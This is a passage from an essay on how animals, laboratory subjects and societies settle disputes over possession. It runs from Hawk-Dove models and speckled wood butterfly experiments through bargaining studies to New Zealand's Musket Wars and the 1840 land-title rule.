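As in the war model, fights can still break out if the two sides disagree about their relative strength. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished such disagreement from the use of a cue that predicts the winner poorly. Animals can settle contests by horn size even if it is a poor predictor of who would win, as long as they agree on whose horns are larger. Animals that respect ownership can also have little evidence of how hard their rivals would fight. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, point out that a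 rule based on roles is stable only if fights would be damaging enough, yet animals that follow the rule normally don't fight.

Maynard Smith and Parker also modelled animals that discover which is stronger by fighting in rounds. Winning the contest added 10 to an animal's payoff, and losing successive rounds subtracted 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. When the stronger animal won every round, the weaker one gave up after the first. When the stronger animal won 70 per cent of rounds, its opponent held out until the third. When the two were equal, 72 per cent of animals were prepared to continue for four rounds. If strength is the only cue, a weak challenger gaining on its rival is therefore likely to face the most damaging contests when the two become equally strong.

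### The speckled wood butterflies

The best-known test of the owner-respecting rule began by chance, when the biologist Nick Davies was living in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, and noticed male speckled wood butterflies spiralling around each other in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. He described the work in an interview, *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018). Between 25 July and 30 August 1976, Davies marked several hundred butterflies with felt-tip pens and watched them all day. A male would perch in a sunspot, court any female that came past, and fly up to meet any other male. After a spiral flight of a few seconds, the intruder left and the owner returned to its perch.

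Davies then did a series of experiments:

1. He caught the owner of a sunspot in a net and waited for another male to arrive. The newcomer settled and began to defend the sunspot in every case, which suggested that owners had been keeping other males out.
2. He released the original owner after the newcomer had settled. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two and the original owner had held the sunspot for hours.
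3. To check whether time in the net had weakened the owners, he released some of them into empty sunspots. They all quickly took possession again.
4. He tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing. He succeeded in about five cases, and when the two males eventually met, they had an unusually fierce fight.

Davies concluded in 1978 that the resident always wins, and many theorists took his results as evidence for an arbitrary convention. His second experiment seems to rule out strength as the explanation, because the same male won as an owner and lost as an intruder. His last experiment suggests that animals fight when each thinks it is the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker had already reported an unpublished experiment by Gilbert that suggests the same thing. Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks.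 When he released both on the same day, they had a long and physically damaging fight.

Later observations of speckled woods did not fit the convention. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed contests in Sweden that averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days of the study and became shorter over the season. They also reported 17 cases in which an original owner took its sunspot back from a newcomer. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded from controlled experiments that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. Their results suggested that residents win because more aggressive males tend to accumulate as residents.

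Motivation also seems to matter. Leimar and McNamara cite an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and were more likely to win. The sunspots are worth defending, since Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) found in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* that residents in an enclosure got about twice as many matings as other males. But researchers have struggled to find a physical trait that predicts the winner. In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, age and body shape made little difference, while more active and exploratory males were more likely to win.

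Davies's marking method may also have affected his results. He used several colours and regrets never checking whether males with certain colours did better. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes a later experiment in which speckled woods with a red mark won more often than those with a green one. It is also unclear what a butterfly loses when it is defeated, and so whether *C* exceeds *V*, as the simple model requires. The review *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* describes males flying around and chasing each other without any apparent physical attack.

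Davies now thinks he accepted the convention explanation too quickly, and he suspects that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability. He suggests that his intruders gave up easily because the summer was exceptionally sunny and sunspots were plentiful. Most males in the canopy eventually got a sunspot, and he compares them to passengers waiting for a seat on a bus. This still doesn't explain why original owners lost every contest after such short absences. One proposal is that the owners cooled down in the net, but males in the canopy were in warm sunshine too, and later studies have cast doubt on the idea.

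Great tits show a more gradual change of ownership. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed resident pairs for various lengths of time and released them after other pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. Fights were fiercest after intermediate periods, when both pairs had some claim to be the owner. The replacements' growing advantage resembles Hume's claim that long possession eventually defeats an earlier title, although they may have won more often because they had come to value the territory more as they learned their way around it.

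### Animals with nothing to lose

The simple model treats *V* and *C* as fixed. Grafen (1987) objected in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that both depend on how the rest of the population behaves. If everyone respects ownership, an animal that wins a territory can expect to keep it for a long time, which makes *V* large. An animal without a territory may have almost no chance of ever breeding, so it loses little by dying, which makes *C* small. Widespread respect for ownership therefore gives intruders a reason to fight owners.

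Suppose winning a territory is worth 4 offspring more than waiting, but an intruder that waits can expect only 0.5 offspring in the rest of its life. The most it can lose by fighting is that 0.5, so it should attack if its chance of winning is above 0.5/4.5, or one in nine. Grafen called this the "desperado effect". It is strongest when territories last a long time, animals can't breed without one, and vacancies are rare. He thought Davies's butterflies might be an exception because their sunspots soon disappear and new ones keep forming.

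The same problem affects any rule that makes some animals lose for the rest of their lives, such as a rule that the larger adult wins. A rule that favours older animals avoids the problem, because a young animal that stays out of fights now can expect to win when it is older.

In extreme cases, animals with no future fight to the death. Leimar and McNamara give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, only one of which can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge per fig. In the war model, the stronger side was usually the one tempted to challenge an old division. Grafen's argument implies that a much weaker side may also challenge it if it expects to get nothing by waiting.

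Grafen also doubted that owners' frequent victories show that intruders have much respect for ownership. An intruder may approach only to see whether a territory is vacant, or to test several owners and find the weakest. An observer would record many quick retreats and perhaps one serious fight, even though the intruder had always planned to fight for a territory.

Kokko and colleagues took up Grafen's point about changing payoffs but reached a conclusion more favourable to ownership. They noted that desperation alone doesn't explain why owners and intruders should behave differently, since an owner that loses its territory also loses its chance to breed. In their model, owners produce offspring at a constant rate. Animals without territories, called floaters, fill vacancies when owners die and regularly meet living owners, whom they can challenge. The loser of a fight dies with a fixed probability.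 The model calculates the number of floaters, the rate of vacancies and the animals' lifespans from how aggressively they behave.

Fighting by floaters is self-limiting. When more floaters fight, more of them die, so the survivors have less competition for vacant territories and more reason to wait for one. Owners, however, have more reason to fight, because a territory is more valuable when there are fewer floaters to challenge for it. This often leads to partial respect, in which owners always defend their territories and floaters challenge them only some of the time.

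Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and rates at which floaters meet owners, always starting from a population in which everyone fought. In 592 cases the population evolved full or partial respect for ownership. In 398 cases everyone kept fighting, and in only 10 did owners end up giving way to intruders. The opposite rule was still stable whenever full respect was, but evolution hardly ever reached it from this starting point. (The 592 cases don't mean that about 60 per cent of real species should respect ownership, because real species don't have randomly chosen death rates.)

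All the animals in those runs were equally strong. When Kokko and colleagues added strong and weak animals to one version of the model, floaters challenged owners in 23 per cent of encounters instead of 40 per cent. Strong animals had accumulated as owners. They made up 94 per cent of owners but only 48 per cent of floaters, so ownership had become a sign of strength. Differences in strength thus reinforced a convention that existed without them. But the model fixes each animal's strength at birth, so it can't be used to test whether respect for ownership would survive if floaters rapidly became stronger than owners.

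They accept that Kemp and Wiklund's experiments are inconsistent with a convention among equally strong butterflies. Those results fit a version of their model in which intruders always fight but owners, being stronger, usually win. They also warn that studies limited to actual fights can miss most of the evidence for a convention. In one study of cichlid fish, the researcher left out the 95 per cent of cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight. In a much later review of the field, Leimar and McNamara still think that owners win mainly because they are stronger or more motivated.

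### From animals to people and states

Robert Sugden applied the Hawk-Dove game to human property in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). In his account, people learn conventions from experience instead of inheriting them. They settle on possession rather than some other difference partly because it is prominent in Schelling's sense, since people notice it easily and can extend it by analogy to new kinds of property. People who are sometimes possessors and sometimes challengers gain from such a rule over time, but those who expect to own nothing for life may have little reason to follow it. This is the main difficulty with the account, and Grafen raised the same one for animals.

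The economist Herbert Gintis, in *The Evolution of Private Property* (2007), connected the animal models to the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. If holders will fight harder to keep something than challengers will to take it, challengers may leave them alone even without courts. But economists disagree about whether the endowment effect reflects a real preference. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that it can disappear when experimenters train subjects carefully and keep their choices anonymous.

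Dominic Johnson and Monica Duffy Toft extended the argument to states in *Grounds for War* (2014). They argued that humans, like many other animals, have evolved a tendency to fight hard for territory, which could help explain why states go to war over land of little material value. In the game, respect for ownership prevents fighting only if both sides agree who the owner is, so conflict is more likely when each side considers the land its own.

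The main problem with this extension is that states, unlike animals, don't pass on their strategies to offspring, and leaders who order a war rarely bear most of its losses. A disposition that evolved in individuals therefore need not govern what a state does.

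## Laboratory bargaining when old claims and new payoffs conflict

An owner in the wild is often also the stronger animal, so it is hard to tell whether intruders respect its ownership or its strength. Experimenters can separate the two by assigning ownership at random, or by giving two people very different claims but equal bargaining power. They can then change the payoffs to see what happens to the old claims.

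### People who can fight over resources

DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, built a virtual world in which participants controlled avatars that could gather food and fight each other for it, and could exchange the food for cash. In one condition the food lay in patches, and the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. In the other, the food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare, and no ownership convention appeared.

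This makes sense if people need an ownership rule only when they have something to fight over. When food is evenly spread, someone who meets a rival can easily eat elsewhere, but leaving a rich patch means giving up a lot. If so, people who have lived with plenty may have no convention ready when a resource becomes scarce. But the first arrivals may also have won because they valued the patch more and fought harder for it, which would fit Gintis's account of the endowment effect.

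In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) removed most such advantages by having 474 people, mostly students in Rome, play 30 rounds of the Hawk-Dove game. They put the players in groups of six and paired them at random within these groups each round. Each pair competed for 50 tokens, worth €1. A Hawk facing a Dove took all 50, two Hawks lost 25 each, and two Doves got 15 each because sharing had a cost. The instructions never mentioned property or possession.

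Before each contest, something happened that distinguished the two players without affecting their payoffs in the game. It took one of five forms:

| Treatment | What happened before the contest | How people then played |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | The player who did more of a tedious task got the tokens | Possessors fought most often, and intruders mostly gave way |
| Treasure Trove | The first player to find a hidden treasure got the tokens | Similar, with slightly less fighting by possessors |
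| Gift | The computer gave one player the tokens at random | Possessors fought less often, and fewer pairs followed the owner-respecting rule |
| Master Red | The first player to find the treasure got only a colour label | Players mostly gave way to the finder |
| Lucky Red | The computer gave each player a colour at random | No clear convention emerged |

In theory, any of these differences could have prevented fights. If players ignore them, the equilibrium is to play Hawk seven times in twelve, so both players lose money in about a third of contests. The random colours, red and blue, could have worked as well as possession, but players hardly used them. Fabbri and colleagues found that possession led players to coordinate on the owner-respecting rule and never on its opposite.

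The odds that a possessor played Hawk were about 40 per cent lower if the computer had handed out the tokens at random than if the possessor had worked for them, after allowing for age, sex, attitudes to risk and similar differences. Hume's worry that people would argue about merit didn't apply here, because the computer announced who had won the task.

The players were equally strong throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how unequal players can be before they stop respecting possession. It does avoid Grafen's problem of animals with nothing to lose, because a player who gave way in one round could own the tokens in the next, and a mistake cost 50 cents. Fabbri and colleagues mention other experiments in which one person can take money from another who has no way to respond. Even then, people show some restraint. Hume's convention can't explain this, because the taker has no reason to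 fear retaliation.

### Claims that can no longer be paid

*Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl 2003; journal version 2005) put 45 pairs of first-year students in Vienna in the position of two department heads whose firm had promised them salaries of 1,660 and 830 points. The firm's salary budget then fell from 2,490 points to 2,050, so it couldn't pay both in full.

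The students earned their claims in a 16-question general knowledge quiz, with the larger claim going to the better performer in each pair. Each pair then rolled two dice, which gave them a one-in-twelve chance of being paid both claims in full. Otherwise the two students had 15 minutes to agree by computer on how to divide the 2,050 points, which were worth about €15. They could propose any division and attach messages to their proposals. If they didn't agree, both got only a fee for showing up.

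The quiz therefore had no effect on what either student could get by refusing a deal. In earlier experiments with equally strong bargainers and no prior claims, almost everyone had agreed on an equal split. In this experiment, only 11 per cent of agreements were equal. The most common agreement gave the better performer two-thirds, in proportion to the old claims, and the better performer's average share was 60.5 per cent.

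The students could also have derived other divisions from the old claims. If each student had given up the same number of points (220), the better performer would have received 70 per cent. If the weaker performer had received the smaller claim in full, the better performer would have been left with just under 60 per cent. So when people can no longer keep to an old division, it may still help them find a new one, but they first have to agree on how to adapt it.

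Before the bargaining began, Gächter and Riedl privately asked each student what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The better performers said on average that they should get 64.0 per cent, and the weaker performers said that the better performers should get 61.6 per cent. Most of the weaker performers thus accepted that they should get less than half. During the bargaining, the weaker performers sent 28 messages about fairness, and in 13 of them they argued that better performance deserved a larger share.

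Small disagreements about fairness still delayed agreement. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares that the two students considered fair for themselves added up to more than the whole. When these pairs reached agreement, they took an average of 737 seconds, compared with 435 seconds for the others. The delay did them no harm because nothing else changed in the meantime. But if one side's power had been rising quickly, five extra minutes out of fifteen could have made the proposed division out of date before they accepted it.

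Seven of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money never agreed, and both students in each of those pairs lost everything. Their first offers had been nearly 28 percentage points apart, twice the gap in the pairs that agreed. But better performers who thought they deserved more still tended to earn more, even when the pairs that never agreed are included. People may therefore have an incentive to insist on an old claim, even though doing so sometimes destroys what they are dividing.

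Gächter and Riedl ran another 22 pairs and asked the fairness question before anyone took the quiz. The better performers again got about 62 per cent on average, but this time the answers didn't predict how individual students bargained. This suggests that the claims themselves moved the settlements away from an equal split, rather than a wish to act consistently with the answers students had just given about fairness.

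Claims from an eight-minute quiz had a strikingly large effect, even though they had only a small chance of paying out in full. But the experiment changed the size of the budget and left the two students with equal bargaining power. Since both got nothing if they failed to agree, the bargaining range included almost every possible division. The old claims helped people choose within that range, and nobody had to decide whether to honour a claim that would leave them worse off than having no agreement.

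### Changing what each side gets without a deal

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) varied the two sides' bargaining strength. Subjects bargained with a series of opponents, and each time the experimenters drew new, unequal disagreement payoffs and told both players what they were.

The usual theory predicts that each player gets his disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left. Suppose two players are dividing 100 and each would get 20 without a deal. That leaves 60, so each gets 50. If one player's disagreement payoff rises to 40, only 40 is left, and he should get 60. Anbarci and Feltovich found that subjects responded only about half as much as predicted, so in this example he would get about 55.

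Anbarci and Feltovich found this both when players bargained freely and when each submitted one final demand. It persisted in later rounds, so inexperience doesn't explain it, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. They also showed that the standard theory can't account for the result even if people dislike risk. A model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, had mixed success at best. A simple model in which players care about each other's payoffs did better.

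We can use the war model to see how such a weak response would affect peace. Suppose that A and B each hold half of the valley and that a war would cost each side a tenth of the valley's value. If the border never moves, A gains by attacking once its chance of winning passes 0.6. If the border moves fully with power, A's share always equals its chance of winning, and it never gains by attacking. If the border moves half as far, A holds 0.6 of the valley when its chance of winning is 0.7, which equals its expected value from war. A's chance of winning can therefore rise by 20 points, rather than the 10 possible with a fixed border, before any further rise would make A gain by attacking.

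This calculation assumes that states would respond as weakly as the subjects did, which the experiment can't establish. The subjects also had no existing division to defend, because they met a new opponent each time. If they held back out of concern for the other player, they probably preferred equal payoffs. A preference for equal payoffs would help preserve an old division that was close to equal but undermine one that gave most of the valley to one side.

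### Focal points that favour one side

Schelling's subjects were good at matching each other's choices when they had identical interests. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of later research, reports that experimenters have widely replicated this kind of result. But any division of property gives one side something the other might have had, so a focal point for property has to work when the parties prefer different outcomes.

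In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested focal points with games in which two people must make the same choice without talking. In one game, they asked people to imagine being matched with a University of Chicago student, with each choosing which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. When the payoffs were the same for both players, salient labels often brought them together. When each player would get more at a different building, the labels lost much of their effect and players often failed to meet, even when the difference in payoffs was tiny.

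Suppose that meeting at the famous building pays you $5.10 and me $5.00, and meeting at the other one pays you $5.00 and me $5.10. We would each lose about five dollars by missing each other, so we should both go to the famous building rather than fight over ten cents. But you might suspect that I will hold out for my extra ten cents, so you go to the other building to meet me. If I think the same about you, I go to the famous building and we miss each other. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead in this way, and so don't reach a choice that both could predict.

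Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes in games of this kind and found that higher stakes led more players to coordinate on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. In the unequal games, the coordination rate stayed close to what it would be in an equilibrium where players ignore the labels and choose at random. With payoffs as similar as $5.00 and $5.10, that rate is about half the time.

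These results seem to count against possession as a focal point, but people coordinate much better in a game that more closely resembles dividing property. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed pairs of players a table with valuable objects on it, some closer to one player's base and some closer to the other's. Closeness did not affect an object's value. Each player silently chose which objects to claim, and both got nothing if their claims overlapped. Isoni and colleagues found that closeness was a powerful focal point that helped players avoid conflicting claims, even when it gave one of them more than the other.

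Several differences between the games could explain this. A building's fame makes it a good place to meet, but it gives neither player a reason to think he deserves the extra ten cents. Closeness connects each object to a particular player, so both can see who would naturally take what. Players in the table game also decide what to claim for themselves, whereas players in the skyscraper game choose between two pairs of payoffs, which may tempt them to compare who gets more. Finally, with only two buildings, players who ignore fame will still often meet by luck. Eight objects can be divided in 256 ways, so two players who ignore closeness are unlikely to make compatible claims that cover all eight.

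Possession is more like closeness than fame because it connects a person to a thing. This suggests that old holdings could remain focal even though they give one side more than the other. However, as in Schelling's tax puzzle, a party can change what seems obvious by changing the question. A party that is growing stronger can ask why it should get only a third of the valley, instead of which side of the river is its own, and so make the dispute look more like the skyscraper game.

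Open negotiation can also weaken the effect of closeness. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players negotiate over the objects until a deadline. In some games, dividing the objects by closeness would have been unnecessarily unequal or wasted some of the value. Players still tended strongly to agree on efficient divisions with as little inequality as possible. An old border may therefore be more vulnerable when the two sides can discuss a fairer one, even if neither has become stronger.

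Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) made it more tempting to ignore the other player's share, because claiming every disc on the table was a dominant strategy for a purely selfish player. Between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything, depending on the game, but players were still significantly more likely to claim discs near them than discs further away. Some players favoured by closeness seemed unwilling to accept the advantage, perhaps because they thought it was unfair. Restraint was therefore common but far from universal, which is a problem if a settlement needs it from both sides.

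### Bargaining when power is about to shift

In all of these experiments, people bargain over what they can get now. No participant is in the position of a declining side, which may do better to fight before its rival grows stronger.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), participants repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied how likely they were to interact again. His model predicts that cooperation becomes harder as future interaction becomes more likely, because the declining side stands to lose more by letting its rival grow stronger. In most research on cooperation, by contrast, people behave better when they expect to meet again, because cheating now can hurt them later.

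We can see why by changing the earlier two-period example. B's chance of winning a war was 0.7 today and would be 0.2 tomorrow, and a war reduced each side's payoff by 0.1. Now suppose tomorrow's pie may never appear. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it does, fighting today is worth 0.95 to B. Waiting can be worth as much as 1.05, so A can prevent a war by giving B enough of today's pie. If the chance is 90 per cent, fighting is worth 1.23 and waiting at most 1.09, so B attacks. B prefers to fight whenever the chance is above two in three.

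Tingley's results supported the prediction: outcomes were more inefficient when participants were more likely to play again. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, later studied the same problem by randomly assigning subjects to conditions that create it. Random assignment matters because states that face rapid shifts in power also differ from other states in many ways, so it is hard to tell from history how much the shift itself contributed to a war.

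None of these experiments gives one player prior possession and then changes the players' relative strength. Fabbri and colleagues' game could be adapted to do this. When both players choose Hawk in that game, each in effect has an even chance of gaining 50 tokens or losing 100. If intruders knew that possessors would resist, they would gain by fighting only if their chance of winning were above two-thirds. Experimenters could let players get used to respecting possession for 15 rounds, then raise the intruder's chance to 60 per cent in some groups and 70 per cent in others. If players stopped respecting possession at 60 per cent, when the owner-respecting rule is still stable, the change itself would seem to have weakened their confidence in the convention. Experimenters could also compare a sudden change with a gradual one to see whether speed matters.

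Even that experiment would leave out much of what makes real shifts in power dangerous. The losers lose only a few euros, and nobody can kill an opponent or permanently take away his ability to fight. Higher stakes can't fully solve this, because no laboratory can expose people to a risk comparable to losing a war. Experimenters also usually tell both players about a change in power at the same time, while rival states often learn about it at different times and interpret it differently. This difference is easier to study, because an experimenter could change the odds and tell only one player.

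## New Zealand's Musket Wars and the 1840 rule on land title

Early nineteenth-century New Zealand came close to the missing experiment, in which one side becomes much stronger after both are used to respecting possession. From about 1818, a few Māori tribes acquired muskets in large numbers, years before most of their rivals. Over the next two decades, war drove many tribes off their land. Britain took control of the country in 1840, and colonial judges later ruled that, with few exceptions, land belonged to whoever had held it in that year.

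### Grounds for holding land before the muskets

Māori land belonged to tribes and sub-tribes, and no individual could sell it to an outsider. A group that claimed land needed a recognised ground for doing so, called a *take*. Riseborough and Hutton (1997), in *The Crown's Engagement with Customary Tenure in the Nineteenth Century*, discuss three main grounds, following an account that the land court judge Norman Smith published in 1942:

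- Ancestry (*take tupuna*) meant descent from an earlier owner, such as the person who discovered the land.
- Conquest (*take raupatu*) meant taking the land in war.
- Gift (*take tuku*) meant a public transfer that the giver's tribe had accepted, often with conditions.

Each of these normally had to be backed by occupation. People who claimed through an ancestor pointed to things he had done on the land without opposition, such as building a house, setting an eel weir or catching rats. A war party that won a battle and went home gained no title. *Ko Wai Te Mana Whenua*, a legal study of Māori authority over land, lists maintained occupation as a ground in its own right.

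The extent of conquest varied. The victors might expel or kill everyone, or keep the survivors as servants and let them use part of their old land. But members of a defeated group who hid in the bush or married into the victorious tribe could keep some of their rights. During the wars, parties of Ngāti Raukawa took "nominal possession" of Ngāti Apa's country as they marched through it. According to a pamphlet in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, this claim was worthless against Ngāti Apa, who had withdrawn unconquered into the interior, but it might have held against later adventurers passing through.

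Ancestry backed by occupation is close to what Hume called first possession and long possession. Unlike the owner-respecting rule, however, Māori custom made an intruder that fought, won and stayed the new owner. Custom could therefore settle who owned the land after a war, but it gave a much stronger tribe less reason not to start one. (Smith was describing custom as the land court applied it, and Riseborough and Hutton note that the court simplified it and strongly favoured evidence of recent occupation.)

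### How the muskets spread

The first muskets made little difference. In 1807 or 1808, Ngāti Whātua ambushed and defeated Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, at Moremonui, even though Ngāpuhi had some muskets and Ngāti Whātua had only traditional weapons. *Musket wars* (Keane, 2012) explains that the early guns were often old and poor, and that their owners had too little powder to practise with. Muskets were also very expensive. In 1820 one cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs.

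By about 1818 Ngāpuhi had enough muskets to raid the Bay of Plenty successfully, and in 1821 their chief Hongi Hika returned from Sydney with hundreds more. He defeated Ngāti Pāoa at Auckland that year, Ngāti Maru and the Waikato tribes in 1822, Te Arawa in 1823 and Ngāti Whātua in 1825. But when two sections of Ngāpuhi fought each other in 1819, they kept to traditional weapons because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses.

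Other tribes moved as well as fought. Waikato expelled Ngāti Toa from the fertile harbour of Kāwhia in 1821, after Ngāti Toa's chief, Te Rauparaha, negotiated safe passage. Ngāti Toa settled around Kāpiti Island, near Wellington, where they could trade with Europeans, and then conquered much of the South Island with their allies. Waikato also invaded Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, and forced several tribes there to move south. Two of these, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, chartered a British ship in 1835 and invaded the Chatham Islands, about 900 kilometres east of the South Island. They killed many of the islanders, the Moriori, and enslaved the rest.

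The war model may explain why the years after 1821 were so dangerous. Ngāpuhi had a reason to attack early, because their advantage would fade as other tribes bought guns. This explanation is only an inference from the timing, since the evidence of the chiefs' motives points mainly to revenge, land and trade.

Watters's *Musket wars* says that tribes tried to avoid fighting through diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and flight, and commonly turned to acquiring arms when these failed. Some agreements held. The Ngāpuhi chief Te Wera, for example, made peace with Ngāti Kahungunu, then lived among them and helped defend them.

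### Deaths and displacement

Nobody knows how many people died. Keane considers about 20,000 deaths likely, including indirect ones. *Musket Wars Page 2* (2021) reproduces an overview from NZHistory, a government history website. According to the overview, the wars may have killed more people, out of a population of perhaps 100,000, than the 18,000 New Zealanders who died in the First World War. Other NZHistory summaries put the deaths at "many thousands" or "tens of thousands".

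The usual figures imply that about one person in five died, but they are rough. The deaths were spread over more than 20 years, and the total depends on how many deaths from hunger and illness one attributes to the fighting. Keane adds that disease did much more harm to the Māori population in the following decades.

Estimates of the number who fled are even vaguer, usually just "thousands". An 1866 court case gives some idea of the scale, as people living in four other parts of the country made 572 claims to a single block of land in Taranaki that they or their parents had left.

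### What caused the wars and what ended them

The historian Angela Ballara disputes the name "Musket Wars". According to NZHistory, she argues that the wars were about custom and old scores, and would have happened without muskets, which only made them more destructive. Several cases fit this view. Ngāpuhi eventually took revenge on Ngāti Whātua for the defeat at Moremonui, where two of Hongi's brothers had died. Waikato and Ngāti Toa had already fought over Kāwhia many times. DigitalNZ's *The Musket Wars 1818* describes how Te Rauparaha sacked a settlement whose chief had threatened to rip open his belly with the tooth of a barracuda or shark.

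Old grievances help explain whom a tribe attacked, but not why the attacks became so successful and widespread when they did. Ngāpuhi had the same grievance against Ngāti Whātua in 1810 as in 1825, but by 1825 they had hundreds more muskets. In the war model, a desire for revenge makes the attacker more willing to bear the losses of war, which narrows the margin, while a shipment of guns can move *p* past it.

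Ballara and another historian, James Belich, argue that the potato contributed more to the bloodshed than the musket. For ritual reasons only men could grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, so they had little time for war outside the summer. Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also produced more food per hectare. War parties could carry the surplus and travel much further, and they brought back captives who grew more potatoes. *Musket Wars Wright and Ballara* (2009), a set of notes on a history blog, dates the potato's arrival among Ngāpuhi to 1794, more than 20 years before their great campaigns. This suggests that potatoes alone weren't enough, but tribes also used potatoes to buy muskets, so the two causes are hard to separate. The potato best explains how far war parties travelled, which exposed tribes that had been safe because attackers couldn't feed an army on the way.

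Growing equality in arms is a good explanation for the decline of fighting in the 1830s. According to the same notes, most warriors had muskets by then. Other tribes defeated a Ngāpuhi war party in 1831, and Waikato drove back another in 1832. In the South Island, Ngāi Tahu acquired muskets and became much harder for Te Rauparaha to fight. The invasion of the Chathams also fits, because the attackers faced no armed rival there. But Ngāpuhi had also lost Hongi in 1828, when he died, and no other chief could raise such large forces.

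The evidence that Christianity ended the fighting is weaker. Missionaries had lived among Ngāpuhi since 1814, before the worst of the fighting, so their presence alone can't explain when it stopped. Conversion may still have changed how people behaved. Moriori witnesses told a court in 1870 that their conquerors had become less severe once Christianity reached the Chatham Islands, but the Moriori did not get their land back.

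Once tribes were equally armed, further conquest became more difficult. This also protected tribes that had already conquered land and settled on it, so it did not return land to its earlier holders.

### The 1840 rule

In February 1840, Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The English text guaranteed Māori the "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, but did not specify which tribe possessed what. This question became urgent in the 1860s, when the colonial government confiscated several million acres after wars with Māori. The government set up a Compensation Court for people who had lost land without having rebelled. Under separate laws, a Native Land Court decided who owned other Māori land and gave the owners titles they could sell.

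In June 1866 the Compensation Court heard claims to the Oakura block in Taranaki. Many came from people who had fled the Waikato invasions or whose parents had. Chief Judge Francis Dart Fenton and two colleagues ruled that the owners were those who had held the land in 1840. Their reasons, printed in the Compensation Court's *Important Judgments* (1879), were roughly these:

1. Before 1840, land rights had depended on force. A tribe kept its land until a stronger one expelled it and settled there.
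2. Britain had not come to New Zealand to return land to people who had lost or abandoned it before that date.
3. Without a fixed date, the claims would never end. Some people living at Ōtaki, for example, claimed land in Waikato from which others had expelled them, but they had earlier driven other tribes off the same land.

The judges made exceptions for changes after 1840 that the government had approved or tacitly allowed. Many prisoners of war had returned home in this way, and the government had since bought land from them. But of the 572 claims from people living in the Chathams, the South Island, Wellington and the Waikanae and Ōtaki area, the court admitted only three.

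The people still living at Oakura generally accepted that the absentees had rights there. Fenton reports this in the General Assembly's *Further Papers Relative to Native Affairs* (1866), but says the court gave their acceptance little weight because the absentees' dispute was with the Crown. The court thus overrode an understanding the two Māori groups seem to have shared.

The Crown, which enforced the new division, benefited from this. The court calculated that it owed loyal owners about 7,400 acres of usable land even without counting the absentees, but only 2,500 acres remained because the government had set aside the rest for military settlers and for sale. The absentees' claims also outnumbered the 303 ownership entries the court recorded for all residents, loyal and rebel. The judges' worry about endless claims was reasonable, and this benefit doesn't prove that they chose the rule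 to save the Crown land.

### The Chatham Islands in 1870

In 1862, Moriori elders petitioned the governor for the return of their land. The Native Land Court came to the Chathams in 1870 and decided the matter in one week of sittings (Solomon 2019, *Moriori*).

*Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court* (Boast 2010) prints the judgments and some of the testimony. Wi Naera Pomare, the main claimant for Ngāti Mutunga, said, "By the power of my arm we took possession." Another claimant, Rakataau, said that they had caught all the inhabitants and killed those who ran away, "in accordance with our customs". The Moriori claimed the islands through their ancestors, who had lived there for centuries. Their leading witness, Ngamunangapaoa Karaka, said that the invaders had killed about 300 Moriori and later refused to give them separate land to cultivate.

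Judge John Rogan found that Ngāti Mutunga had conquered the islands and kept them by occupation, and were therefore the owners "according to Native custom". Moriori received 4,100 of the roughly 175,000 main-island acres listed in the Waitangi Tribunal's table of the awards. The court dismissed their claim to Pitt Island.

Ngāti Mutunga gained from conquest in the Chathams but lost their old land in Taranaki, because they had been in the Chathams in 1840. Many of them went back to Taranaki in 1868, probably without knowing that the Compensation Court had already rejected the absentees' claims two years earlier. Ngāti Tama returned as well and did even worse:

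| | Land around 1820 | Position in 1840 | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngāti Mutunga | North Taranaki | Conquerors in the Chathams | Little or nothing in Taranaki, about 98% of the Chathams |
| Ngāti Tama | Poutama, in north Taranaki | Conquerors in the Chathams | Lost Poutama in 1882 and had made no claim in the Chathams |
| Moriori | The Chathams | Subjugated in the Chathams | Small reserves |

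### Choosing a date after conquest

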